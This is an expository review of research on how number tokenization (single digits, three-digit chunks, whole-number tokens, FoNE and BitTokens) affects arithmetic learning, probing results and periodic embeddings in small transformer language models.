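In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with the Llama 3.1 architecture at 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on a single task, with up to ten million problems for each number length. At 0.9 billion parameters, with numbers of one to eight digits, one-digit tokens gave the best accuracy in integer addition, decimal addition and integer multiplication, while three-digit tokens did poorly.

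Both studies grouped digits from the right, so the mismatch between operand and answer groups that hurt GPT-3.5 can't explain why three-digit chunks did worse here. Three-digit chunks seem harder to learn from even when they are aligned.

But some of the gap may come from how both studies equalized training. They compared models after the same number of problems, which gives a single-digit model more computation because each problem takes more tokens. Zhou and colleagues also packed their problems into sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each sequence holds about 80 sums like the one above in single digits and about 170 in groups of three, so the same problems filled more training batches for the single-digit model. Neither study gave the three-digit model extra problems until the token counts matched.

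### Why chunks take longer to learn

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of base 10 to token frequency. If all 524,288 problems in their largest set had the same shape as the example, each digit would occur about 1.2 million times and each three-digit group about 4,700 times on average.

The difference is larger for pairs. There are only 100 ordered pairs of digits, so the training set for a model that adds column by column would include each pair about 37,000 times. If the model instead adds group by group, there are a million ordered pairs of three-digit groups, and each would appear about once, so the model can't get far by memorizing their sums. It has to learn which digits each token stands for, or find some other representation in which similar pairs have similar sums.

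Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues used roughly a hundred times as many different problems, enough to show each pair of groups dozens of times, and their 0.9-billion-parameter model still did poorly with three-digit groups. They add that a number token is harder to predict than a word because the model has to calculate it, and that a longer token requires the model to do more of the calculation in one prediction. The tokenizer in these experiments determines both how a model reads the operands and how it writes the answer. Baeumel and colleagues later separated these two effects.

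Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that short tokens help even when numbers are split irregularly. The researchers cut numbers at random into pieces of one to three digits, so the same number could be split differently each time. The 0.9-billion-parameter model learned addition better from these pieces than from regular groups of three, and did better on numbers longer than those in its training data. It still did worse than with single digits. Random pieces of one or two digits also helped with longer numbers, but slightly lowered accuracy at lengths seen in training. Yang and colleagues think the model had already mastered regular groups of two, so the variation mainly added noise.

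### Training on ordinary text

Hugging Face trained five models of about 1.45 billion parameters on roughly 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. This is closer to how a language model learns arithmetic from web pages than training on arithmetic alone. Three of the models used the tokenizers of GPT-2 (irregular), Llama 3 (left-to-right groups of three) and DeepSeek-V2 (single digits). The other two used versions of the GPT-2 and Llama 3 tokenizers that first grouped digits from the right.

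The test covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with both whole numbers and decimals, after five solved examples. These are the average scores for four of the models:

| Digits | Irregular | L2R chunks | R2L chunks | Single-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

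The one-digit row gives a rough idea of the noise. The two models with groups of three should receive almost identical input on these problems, yet their scores differ by three points. The two-point lead of right-to-left groups over single-digit tokens in the next row is therefore no reason to prefer either. On problems with three or more digits, single-digit tokens lead by nine to fifteen points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

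Hugging Face held the number of training tokens roughly equal, which if anything favoured the models that group digits into chunks, because they could fit slightly more text into the same budget. Models with single-digit tokens were more accurate both here and in the studies that gave them extra computation, so the method of equalizing training is unlikely to account for the whole result.

A different imbalance put the models with groups of three at a disadvantage, because they had the fewest layers. The tokenizers differed in their whole vocabularies as well as in how they split numbers, and a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, so Hugging Face compensated by removing layers. The models with groups of three used Llama 3's vocabulary, the largest of the three at about 128,000 tokens. The models with GPT-2's vocabulary, which is less than half that size, had the most layers,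 yet the one in the table did worst. Depth evidently mattered less than how the tokenizer split numbers.

The comparison between left-to-right and right-to-left grouping is better controlled, because those two models shared a vocabulary. Hugging Face found that grouping digits from the right gave mostly significant improvements, except in multiplication. That exception makes sense because most digit groups in a product depend on several pairs of operand groups, whichever end the grouping starts from.

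Grouping digits from the right did little to improve accuracy with the GPT-2 tokenizer, which still split many of the groups irregularly. Tokenizers differed less in accuracy on simple word problems, although single digits and groups of three generally outperformed irregular tokenization there too.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar result in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They trained small GPT-2-style networks on web text and several number tasks at once, including sorting, addition, multiplication and division. Each task had 30 million examples, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Giving each digit its own token was consistently more accurate than grouping up to three digits per token, but it also used the most tokens.

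### How much one training run can show

Hugging Face estimated the noise in its results by taking the model with the most variable scores and training it three more times with different random seeds. A larger 2026 study, *TokEval*, compared 46 tokenizers using models with 1.27 billion parameters, and retrained five of the configurations several times. On a coding benchmark, models next to each other in the ranking always differed by less than two runs of the same model typically did, so one run per tokenizer can reveal a bad choice but isn't enough to rank the good ones.

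*TokEval* also measured how closely each tokenizer's splits of numbers match right-to-left groups of three digits. Of its 14 tokenizer measures, only this one significantly predicted how well the models compressed unseen code, with a rank correlation of −0.62 (negative means better alignment went with better compression). This is weak evidence that alignment itself helps, because the same measure also predicted scores on a test of English grammar, where digits hardly matter. *TokEval* traced the grammar correlation to a difference between the algorithms that built the vocabularies.

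The main obstacle to better evidence is the compute needed to do a full training run for each tokenizer. *You Only Train Once* proposes training a single model on many number tokenizers at once and gradually adjusting how often it uses each one. This approach took much less compute and found tokenizers that performed well in arithmetic. But a model trained on a mixture may not learn what it would learn from one tokenizer, as Yang and colleagues' results with random cuts show.

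Researchers can also reuse models that others have trained. *TokSuite* (2025) provides fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, along with a test set that includes basic arithmetic questions in several languages. Its main measure is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when a question appears in a different form. This measure is useful for studying robustness, but a model that is poor at arithmetic can still score well on it.

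### Does the gap close in larger models?

Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the advantage of base 10 shrinks as models grow, up to 12 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues did see a sign of this at 3 billion parameters, where two-digit tokens matched single-digit tokens on addition problems. Three-digit tokens still did worse, but they worked to some extent on numbers longer than those in the training data, which they had not done in the smaller models.

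The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly models learn from small training sets, whereas Yang and colleagues measured how well models perform after extensive training. A tokenizer can slow learning in models of every size and still allow a large model to catch up eventually. Yang and colleagues' largest model also trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, while the smaller ones trained on numbers of up to eight, so its size may not be the only reason it did better with chunks.

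All of these results come from small research models, most of them from 2024, and should not be read as a description of current systems. No study here trained a model anywhere near the size of Trinity Large. The results suggest that a model needs extra training if its tokenizer splits numbers into chunks. Zhou and colleagues think this may be a reasonable tradeoff, because shorter sequences make a model faster and cheaper to run.

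### Changing the tokenizer of a pretrained model

Single-digit tokens (base 10) lost most of their lead when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models instead of training from scratch. All three bases then did about equally well at addition, though base 10 was still better at multiplication. They see this as a point in favour of base 10, because Pythia's original tokenizer often combines several digits, so pretraining should have given the larger bases a head start.

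Changing the tokenizer worked less well for Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of 41 number tasks. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With the usual tokenizer, fine-tuning improved performance considerably on many tasks, and the model matched or surpassed GPT-4o on some of them. When they also changed the tokenizer, performance dropped sharply, and no modified version did better than plain fine-tuning or even the original model.

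Zhou and colleagues compared three fine-tuned numeral systems with one another, so a tie between them doesn't show that switching leaves accuracy unharmed. Yang and colleagues compared a switch with no switch. Llama 3.1 also already added short numbers well, so its accuracy had more room to fall, and the light fine-tuning had to cover dozens of tasks at once. Both results fit the view that a model's skill depends on the tokens it was pretrained with. Long enough retraining might remove this dependence, but neither study tested that.

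### Numbers longer than the training data

Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on numbers with more than ten digits, the maximum length in training. A fine-tuned base-10 model answered 83186863480 + 3 with 8318686351. It had dropped the eleventh digit of the first number and added 3 to the rest. For 39682995318 + 2 it gave 3968299534, one more than this shortcut would produce. The model apparently dropped the final 8 but still carried a one from 8 + 2. It seems to compute carries partly separately from lining up the digits.

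In base 1000, ten-digit and eleven-digit numbers both take four tokens. A fine-tuned model got 90% of sums right when one operand had eleven digits and the other at most eight, although it had never trained on numbers that long. Accuracy quickly fell to zero once an operand reached five tokens. The limit on length therefore depended on the number of tokens, and larger chunks raised it slightly.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, single-digit tokens did best on numbers longer than those in training, by a wide margin in the smaller models. Pretraining may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' models all started from random weights, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that their own models trained from random weights were much worse at lining up numbers of unfamiliar length. One of these models answered 26350789807 + 1 with 2635079091, as if it had added the 1 in several places.

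### One token for the whole number

Some researchers avoid splitting numbers into pieces. They give every number the same token and add a vector computed from the number's value. One such encoding, FoNE, represents a number x by the sine and cosine of 2πx/T for T = 10, 100, 1000 and so on, like a set of clock hands that each complete a turn every T numbers. On the clock with T = 10, 347 sits at 0.7 of a turn and 258 at 0.8. Adding the angles gives 1.5 turns, the same position as 0.5, which matches the last digit of the sum, 605. The clock with T = 100 gives 0.47 + 0.58 = 1.05 turns, which matches the last two digits, 05. Each clock works without a carry from the others. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut, and in their tests a model with FoNE learned to add but struggled to multiply and divide.

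Kreitner and colleagues' own encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits that computers normally use to store decimal numbers. Small models that used it were nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division, but they did worse than models with ordinary digit tokens at calculating the mean of a list. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that splitting a number into several tokens, though slower, gives a model several forward passes in which to refine its answer, while a model with one token per number has to finish in a single pass. Dutulescu and colleagues, who also want representations to reflect a number's value, object to ordinary tokenizers because they are meant to compress text and don't take place value into account.

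### Arithmetic weighed against language

A tokenizer that improves arithmetic may still be a poor choice if it makes a model worse at other tasks. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested three alternatives to a standard BPE tokenizer for both effects. The first was a different way of chunking digits, which the model acquired through distillation, meaning that it was trained to reproduce the predictions of a model with another tokenizer. The second was a special encoding with one token per number, and the third was a model that reads raw bytes. The tests required arithmetic both in plain calculations and as a hidden step in other problems.

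None of the three improved on the BPE baseline's trade-off between arithmetic and language. A byte-level model reads each ordinary digit separately, but it also splits words into bytes, which makes all its text much longer. Its result reflects that added length as well as its treatment of numbers, which may explain why it seems to conflict with the earlier results favoring single digits.

Better results for BPE also don't show that irregular number tokenization is better, since Qwen's tokenizer uses BPE and splits numbers into single digits. The distillation result is closer to Yang and colleagues' failed attempts to change Llama 3.1's tokenizer, because in both cases a model had already built up skills on the old tokens, which put the new ones at a disadvantage. Training a new model from scratch with a single-digit rule avoids both that disadvantage and the longer token sequences of a byte-level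 model.

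## Separating the effect of input tokens from that of output tokens

Switching tokenizers changes both a model's input tokens and its output tokens. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues varied the two separately. They argue that output tokenization causes the differences between tokenizers, because it determines what a model must predict in a single forward pass. Their results support much of this argument, but the format of the operands mattered more than the paper suggests.

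### One prediction or three

During training, the loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that writes 578 as one token makes one prediction among 1,000 numbers, while a model that writes it digit by digit makes three predictions among ten digits, each with its own loss. If both guess at random, each gets the number right one time in 1,000 and has a total loss of 6.91, since ln 1000 equals 3 × ln 10.

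Baeumel and colleagues attribute the difference to how training spreads this difficulty. If a digit-writing model gets only the tens digit wrong, the loss is high at that position and low at the other two. A model that writes whole numbers gets one loss for the entire token, which doesn't indicate which digit was wrong. The digit-writing model can also learn one digit at a time and use the digits it has already written. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, noted that such a model can leave the rest of a sum to later passes.

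A single loss can give partial credit for correct digits, although Baeumel and colleagues say it gives none. Suppose a model has learned only that the answer ends in 8 and spreads its probability evenly over the 100 numbers that do. Its loss falls from 6.91 to 4.61, the same reduction a digit-writing model gets from predicting the 8 correctly. But this is harder for the whole-number model to learn. When the answer is 578, the loss treats 568 and 123 as equally wrong, so the model has to learn from examples that 100 different tokens share a last digit. A digit-writing model doesn't have to learn this, because all of those answers contain the same token, 8.

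A version of FoNE, the encoding that works like a set of clock hands, helps to separate the effect of the number of losses from that of the number of passes. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) had a model write each number in one pass but trained it with a separate ten-way loss for each digit. On six-digit decimal addition, it reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, while models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600. A small model can evidently produce all the digits at once if each has its own loss. But FoNE also changes how the model reads the operands, so the separate losses may explain only part of the gain.

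### The minimal computation hypothesis

Baeumel and colleagues extend the argument to a model's internal vectors. Their minimal computation hypothesis is that a model computes what the current output token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more. The hypothesis predicts that when a model has read a sum and is about to answer, a probe should be able to read every digit of the answer if the model writes it as one token. If the model writes one digit per token, the probe should be able to read the first digit, but its accuracy on later digits should stay at chance.

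Training does put some indirect pressure on a model to compute ahead. Attention lets later positions use the vectors of earlier ones, so the loss on a later digit also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways information about later tokens can arise. In pre-caching, a model computes something useless for the current token because it will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the features that help with the current token happen to help with later ones too.

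To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, whose training does not use the loss at one position to adjust the computation at earlier positions. In one synthetic task, the answer at some positions was the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding inputs x. Normally trained models learned to compute each sine ahead of time. In one version of the task, they reached a loss of 0.003, while myopic models reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss of a small GPT-2 model only from 3.28 to 3.40, but the gap grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

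Models can therefore learn to compute ahead when a task makes it worthwhile. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that how far ahead a model computes depends on the task. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model that writes numbers one digit at a time also computes ahead when adding numbers.

### The two-by-two experiment

Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add two numbers of up to three digits. The operands were either digits or whole numbers, and so was the answer, which gives four conditions. In the main experiment, numbers were written with the least significant digit first, so the four versions of 347 + 231 = 578 were:

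| Operands | Answer | Tokens | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 7, 4, 3, +, 1, 3, 2, =, 8, 7, 5 | 11 |
| digits | whole number | 7, 4, 3, +, 1, 3, 2, =, 578 | 9 |
| whole numbers | digits | 347, +, 231, =, 8, 7, 5 | 7 |
| whole numbers | whole number | 347, +, 231, =, 578 | 5 |

Writing digits in reverse order removes the need for lookahead, because each digit depends only on its own column and those already processed. In 347 + 258 = 605, the model first writes 5, which depends only on 7 + 8. It then writes 0, which depends on 4 + 5 and the carry, and finally 6. When each whole number is a single token, digit order makes no difference.

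Every model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. The loss covered only the answer tokens. For each condition, Baeumel and colleagues tried 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps a network's weights small) with ten random seeds each, for a total of 720 models. A full run was 200,000 steps of 256 problems each.

All sums were at most 999, so that every answer fit into one token. Only about 500,000 such problems exist, and a full run contains 51 million examples, so even the least frequent problems appear about 50 times. Failures here are therefore less likely to be explained by rare tokens, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues had blamed for the slow learning of larger chunks.

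The four conditions also shared a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: the numbers from 0 to 999, the plus and equals signs, and a padding token. The models that wrote digits could therefore output any of these tokens, although only ten were ever correct. The extra outputs probably did little harm. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) increased the number of possible outputs of a small text model from 256 to 4,096 without ever making the new ones correct, and the loss barely changed.

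### Does the input format matter?

Baeumel and colleagues first compared training curves at one combination of settings, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Models that read and wrote digits learned quickly on every seed. Those that read and wrote whole numbers were less accurate, and some seeds did not converge. Models that read one format and wrote the other behaved like the models that used their output format throughout. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the output and are "largely invariant to input tokenization".

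Their best models give a different picture. For each condition they selected the five most accurate checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), as measured on 500 problems held out from training:

| Operands | Answer | Fully correct | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| digits | whole number | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
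| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| whole numbers | whole number | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Switching the answer from digits to whole numbers lowers the score by 1.1 points when the operands are digits and by 13.3 points when they are whole numbers. Making the same switch for the operands lowers it by 1.4 points when the answer is in digits and by 13.6 points when it is a whole number. By this measure, the input format matters about as much as the output format, and a model does badly only when both use whole numbers.

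The curves and the table differ because they come from different settings. All ten selected checkpoints in the mixed conditions used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate used for the curves. At the lower rate, reading digits did not make whole-number answers much easier to learn, but at the higher rate it nearly closed the gap. The curves compare the conditions fairly at one setting, but it did not suit them all equally well. The selected checkpoints are the best of 180 runs, so they show what a condition can achieve but not how reliably it does so.

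Sequence length may account for part of the input effect. A model that reads digits has eight positions in which to compute before it answers, compared with four for a model that reads whole numbers. Accuracy also increases with sequence length across the four conditions, which range from five to eleven tokens. Baeumel and colleagues did not control for length. They could have added meaningless tokens to the shorter sequences, as Singh and Strouse did with GPT-3.5.

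Almost all the wrong answers from the models that read and wrote whole numbers had a wrong units digit, but the hundreds digit was right 96.4% of the time. These models had learned to add approximately, even though their training used a single loss for the whole answer and gave no partial credit for correct digits.

### What the probes found

Baeumel and colleagues then trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the vector at the equals sign, the last position before the answer. They trained separate probes for each layer, using 5,000 problems. With ten possible digits, chance accuracy is about 10%.

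Both predictions held. In models that write digits, the probes could read the units digit, which is written first, but in the last layer their accuracy on the tens digit was 11% when the operands were given as digits and 12% when they were given as whole numbers. For the hundreds digit, it was 10% and 18%. In models that write whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, though the units digit was only partly readable when the operands were also given as whole numbers. Here the results follow the output format much more closely than the input format.

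Two other kinds of probe gave broadly similar results, with one exception each. A probe with a hidden layer, which can detect more complex patterns, predicted the tens and hundreds digits better than chance in the middle layers of models with whole-number operands and digit answers. Baeumel and colleagues think this probe was doing part of the addition itself, because the signal disappeared by the last layer and the linear probe did not detect it. That is plausible, since a powerful enough probe can add two operands if the vector contains both.

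The other exception was a probe that looks for digits arranged around a circle. It failed on models that read and write each number as a single token, even though they usually answered correctly. Baeumel and colleagues infer that these models store the digits in some other form. Their inference is consistent with what *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found, which is that addition with single-token numbers allows several strategies and that the resulting representations depend on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.

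### With the most significant digit first

Language models normally write numbers from the most significant digit, so they again need to look ahead. Baeumel and colleagues distinguish between what the loss rewards and what the task requires. In 347 + 258 = 605, the loss at the first position still rewards only the 6, but the task requires information about columns whose digits the model will write later. They predicted that a probe could now read the later digits to some extent, and repeated the experiment to test this.

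The four best checkpoints were all 100% accurate in both conditions with digit answers. With whole-number answers, average accuracy was about 96% for digit operands and 90% for whole-number operands. The output format therefore had a clearer effect than the input format, which was not the case among the best models in the main experiment.

However, differences of a few points may well be noise. When the operands and the answer are all whole numbers, reversing the digits only renames the tokens, so the task is the same in both experiments. Yet the four best checkpoints averaged 87% in the first and 90% in the second.

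The probes showed much larger differences. For models that write digits, these are the last layer's linear-probe results in both experiments:

| Order of digits | Operands | Second answer digit | Third answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| units first | digits | 11% | 10% |
| units first | whole numbers | 12% | 18% |
| hundreds first | digits | 29% | 13% |
| hundreds first | whole numbers | 69% | 56% |

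As predicted, the later digits became easier to read when the task required lookahead. The second digit was also easier to read than the third, which makes sense because the tens column affects the hundreds digit more often than the units column does. Baeumel and colleagues see this as an example of breadcrumbs, where the model needs the carry to write the current digit and gets information about the next digit as a by-product.

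This explanation works better for digit operands than for whole-number operands. To write the hundreds digit, a model needs only the carry from the tens column, and the carry reveals little about the tens digit. For random operands, the most likely tens digit of the answer is 0 if the column carries and 9 if it doesn't, and guessing this way is right about 19% of the time. The 29% for digit operands is somewhat above this, but the 69% for whole-number operands is far above it. Models given whole-number operands seem to work out much of the answer before writing its first digit.

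Since both kinds of model write digits, the output format can't explain the gap between 29% and 69%. Perhaps a model with whole-number operands adds their sizes and derives the hundreds digit from the total. That total has to be precise enough to tell 599 from 600, so it also reveals the tens and units. A model that reads digits could instead work out the carry column by column. Baeumel and colleagues did not test this explanation. The result doesn't refute the minimal computation hypothesis, which allows a model to compute more than it needs, but it shows that the output format alone doesn't determine what a probe will detect.

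### The gap between reward and requirement

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some tasks are hard to learn because they require information that the loss never rewards directly. A model can learn this information only as a by-product of getting the current token right, so it may learn it incompletely. They mention the one-digit lookahead of pretrained models as a possible result. In their experiment, though, models that wrote digits still reached 100% accuracy on three-digit sums.

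Multiplication is a stronger example. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with single-digit tokens and the least significant digit first. The third digit of the answer depends on three products of digit pairs and on a carry from the positions before it. The model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the full answers. It soon learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but never the four between the third and the last. A twelve-layer model did no better.

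Bai and colleagues then added a second loss, which trained the model to predict the running sum (the digit products for that position plus the carry) at each answer digit. The two-layer model then reached 99%. The architecture could therefore do the task, but the ordinary loss didn't lead it to learn the intermediate results it needed. Each digit had its own error signal from the start, so separate signals aren't always enough. Writing the units digit first, which closes the gap in addition, didn't close it here either.

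Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, where a digit depends on many distant tokens. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that these dependencies come from how the task is laid out. In schoolbook multiplication, each step involves only two digits and a carry. The objection is compatible with the output argument, because in both accounts the task's format determines how much a model must work out at once.

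Baeumel and colleagues probed only the equals sign in the addition experiment, so they would have missed intermediate results stored at other tokens. Bai and colleagues found such results in another of their models. They trained it to multiply using examples with written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed. The model computed products of digit pairs at earlier tokens, including the operand tokens, and retrieved them when it wrote the answer. Baeumel and colleagues also did not intervene on the vectors to see which information the models use.

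### Larger models and other tasks

The effect of output tokens may change with model size. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already separated input from output tokens, using strings made up of three different characters and generated by an artificial grammar. Predicting three characters at a time instead of one lowered the accuracy of a model with 2.4 million parameters but raised that of a model with 85 million. The addition models, with 3.4 million parameters, are close in size to the smaller model, so larger models might lose less by writing whole numbers at once, or even benefit. However, the tasks differ considerably. The grammar task has only 27 possible three-character combinations, and its models kept only the first character of each prediction.

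Larger input tokens helped Huang and colleagues' models at both sizes, whereas whole-number operands hurt in the addition experiment. Huang and colleagues kept one position per character and gave each position a token covering that character and the two before it, so their larger tokens added information without removing any positions. This contrast fits the idea that whole-number operands do harm partly by shortening the sequence, though it is far from a direct test. The input format can also affect arithmetic after a model has been trained, as Zheng and colleagues found when they regrouped the digits in Llama 3.1's prompts.

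Baeumel and colleagues argue that their reasoning holds at any scale because every model trained to predict the next token computes its loss on output tokens. They are right about the loss, but they acknowledge that they can't say how large the effect is in practice. They also point out that large commercial models use one tokenizer for both input and output, so researchers can't vary the two separately in a finished model. A larger training experiment still seems feasible, since Huang and colleagues trained language models of up to one billion parameters with a separate, much larger input vocabulary.

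The argument also applies only to standard next-token training. Reinforcement learning can reward a complete solution, and a model that reasons in writing can spread a calculation over many forward passes before it answers. Baeumel and colleagues did not study how output tokens affect such models, although many of the comparisons they criticise in a survey of 120 papers involve models with this further training.

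## When training on addition produces periodic number embeddings

The tokenizer also affects the structure of a model's number embeddings, the vectors it looks up for number tokens. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. The embeddings developed patterns that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 when numbers were several tokens long, but not when every number was a single token. They attribute the difference to how written addition wraps around at the end of a token. This explains much of what they found, but one of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with it.

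### Remainders on a clock face

FoNE represents a number's last digit as a position on a circle, like a clock with ten hours. Each number sits at its remainder when divided by 10 (modulo 10), so 7, 17 and 347 all sit at 7. A two-hour clock separates even numbers from odd ones, and a five-hour clock shows remainders modulo 5.

An embedding has a periodic, or Fourier, feature with period T if two directions in it hold values close to cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for each number n. FoNE builds these features in, but training can also produce them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that learned to add modulo 59 and whose embeddings lie on a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/59 for some whole number k. If k is 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle. For other values of k, the numbers go around the circle several times and are arranged in a different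 order.

Fu and colleagues looked for periodic patterns in number embeddings in two ways. They computed a Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly the embeddings of 0 to 999 repeat at each period and shows a periodic pattern as a peak. They also trained linear probes to read a number's remainder modulo T from its embedding. They report the probes' accuracy as Cohen's κ, which rescales it so that 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. With ten possible remainders, an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 50%. The probe is the stricter test, because they prove that a peak in the spectrum is necessary for the probe to succeed but not sufficient.

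### Why a sum of several tokens favours clocks

In groups of three digits, 482731 + 254690 = 737421 becomes 482|731 + 254|690 = 737|421. The right-hand groups add up to 1421. No token holds four digits, so the model has to write 421 and carry a one. The left-hand groups and the carry add up to 482 + 254 + 1 = 737. In general, if a and b are the operand tokens in one place and γ is the carry into it (0 or 1), the answer token is

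c = (a + b + γ) mod 1000.

The model therefore has to write the same token whether the groups add up to 421, as in 200 + 221, or to 1421, as in 731 + 690. Some clocks show the same hour for both totals and others don't:

| Hours on the clock | 421 | 1421 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

The two totals differ by 1000, so they leave the same remainder when divided by any factor of 1000, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model can therefore compute these remainders without determining whether the total passed 999. This doesn't work for 3 or 7, because neither divides 1000.

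This explains why clocks would be useful for producing an answer. *Convergent Evolution* attributes their presence in the input embeddings to tied embeddings, in which the model uses one table for both input and output. To choose an answer token, the model compares its final vector with every row of that table, so if the vector encodes the clock position of the sum, the rows need matching clocks.

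The derivation shows that clocks are a convenient way to solve the task, but not that they are required. A model could also compute the full total and subtract 1000 when necessary. Fu and colleagues' claim that the task forces the model to solve modular subproblems is therefore true of the answers it must produce, but not necessarily of how it computes them.

It also assumes that the groups line up from the right. Llama 3's tokenizer, which Fu and colleagues used by default, groups digits from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the last tokens are 0, 6 and 36, and the formula would give 6, not 36. The final digit is still correct, and remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 depend only on that digit. Those three periods would therefore remain useful in misaligned sums, unlike 4 and 8, which may be one reason why 2, 5 and 10 stand out.

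When the whole sum fits in one token, as in 347 + 231 = 578, the answer is the total itself, with no wrapping around. Fu and colleagues point out that such problems have the same answers modulo 1000 as modulo 1111. A model could place the numbers in order along a straight line and add their positions. Periodic embeddings would still work, but nothing in the task favors periods that divide 1000.

### Nine-digit and three-digit addition

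To test the argument, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from scratch, each on three billion tokens of addition problems. They computed the loss only on the answers. They used two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, with two random seeds for each.

In one task the operands had one to nine digits, so that many numbers took several tokens. All the models learned smoothly and reached nearly perfect accuracy on new problems. With both optimizers, the embeddings had sharp Fourier peaks, and the probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

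The other task used every pair of numbers with a sum of at most 999, so each operand and answer was one token. Here the outcome depended on the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one model learned its training problems and much later, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, abruptly began to solve new ones, a pattern known as grokking. The other AdamW model never fully learned even the training problems, and its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance. Baeumel and colleagues' much smaller models were also unreliable when they read and wrote each number as one token.

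Fu and colleagues also tried a circular probe, which projects each embedding onto a plane and assigns it to the nearest of ten evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each last digit. It identified the last digit for 84% of held-out numbers after nine-digit training, but only 11% after three-digit training, where guessing would give 10%. This test is stricter than a linear probe because all ten digits have to fit in order around a single circle.

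The AdamW model that generalized is the most informative of the single-token models, since only a model that can add shows what addition requires. According to the paper, linear probes stayed near chance for every period in the single-token task. The project's web page makes a weaker claim, that the probe results depended on optimizer and seed. A model could plausibly add single tokens without a clock, and Baeumel and colleagues inferred something similar about their whole-number models.

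### A task small enough to memorize

The two tasks differ in size as well as in number of tokens. The single-token task has only 500,500 problems, and the models saw each about a thousand times. A network with 300 million parameters could store many of the answers without finding any structure in the numbers. The nine-digit task has far too many problems for that. The single-token task also uses some numbers much less than others. For example, 999 occurs as an operand only in 999 + 0 and 0 + 999, so the model has little chance to learn how to add it.

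A further experiment removes part of this confound. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into groups of three digits and one that kept most numbers whole. The embeddings again developed peaks and readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 with the first tokenizer, but developed neither with the second. There are about a trillion pairs of operands with up to six digits, so a model can't have memorized them all.

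But the models in this comparison also differ in how much training each embedding gets. A table that covers every number up to 999,999 has a million rows, while the table for three-digit groups has a thousand. For the same number of training problems, each row in the larger table comes up about 2,000 times less often, so its rows may have had too little training to develop any pattern. And if the whole-number model never learned to add, its embeddings are weak evidence of which representation single-token addition tends to produce.

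However, models can learn clocks even when the set of problems is small. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 problems in addition modulo 113. The models consistently generalized to the rest by placing numbers on circles. Their input and output embedding tables were separate, so clocks don't require tied embeddings.

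These models generalized only with regularization, which discourages large weights. Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to 1, whereas Fu and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.01 for their models. Stronger regularization might have made the single-token models generalize more reliably, which would have given a fairer test of whether they need clocks.

### Keeping the tokens and changing the rule

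A cleaner comparison would represent every number as a single token and vary only whether the sum wraps around. Two studies of much smaller networks did this.

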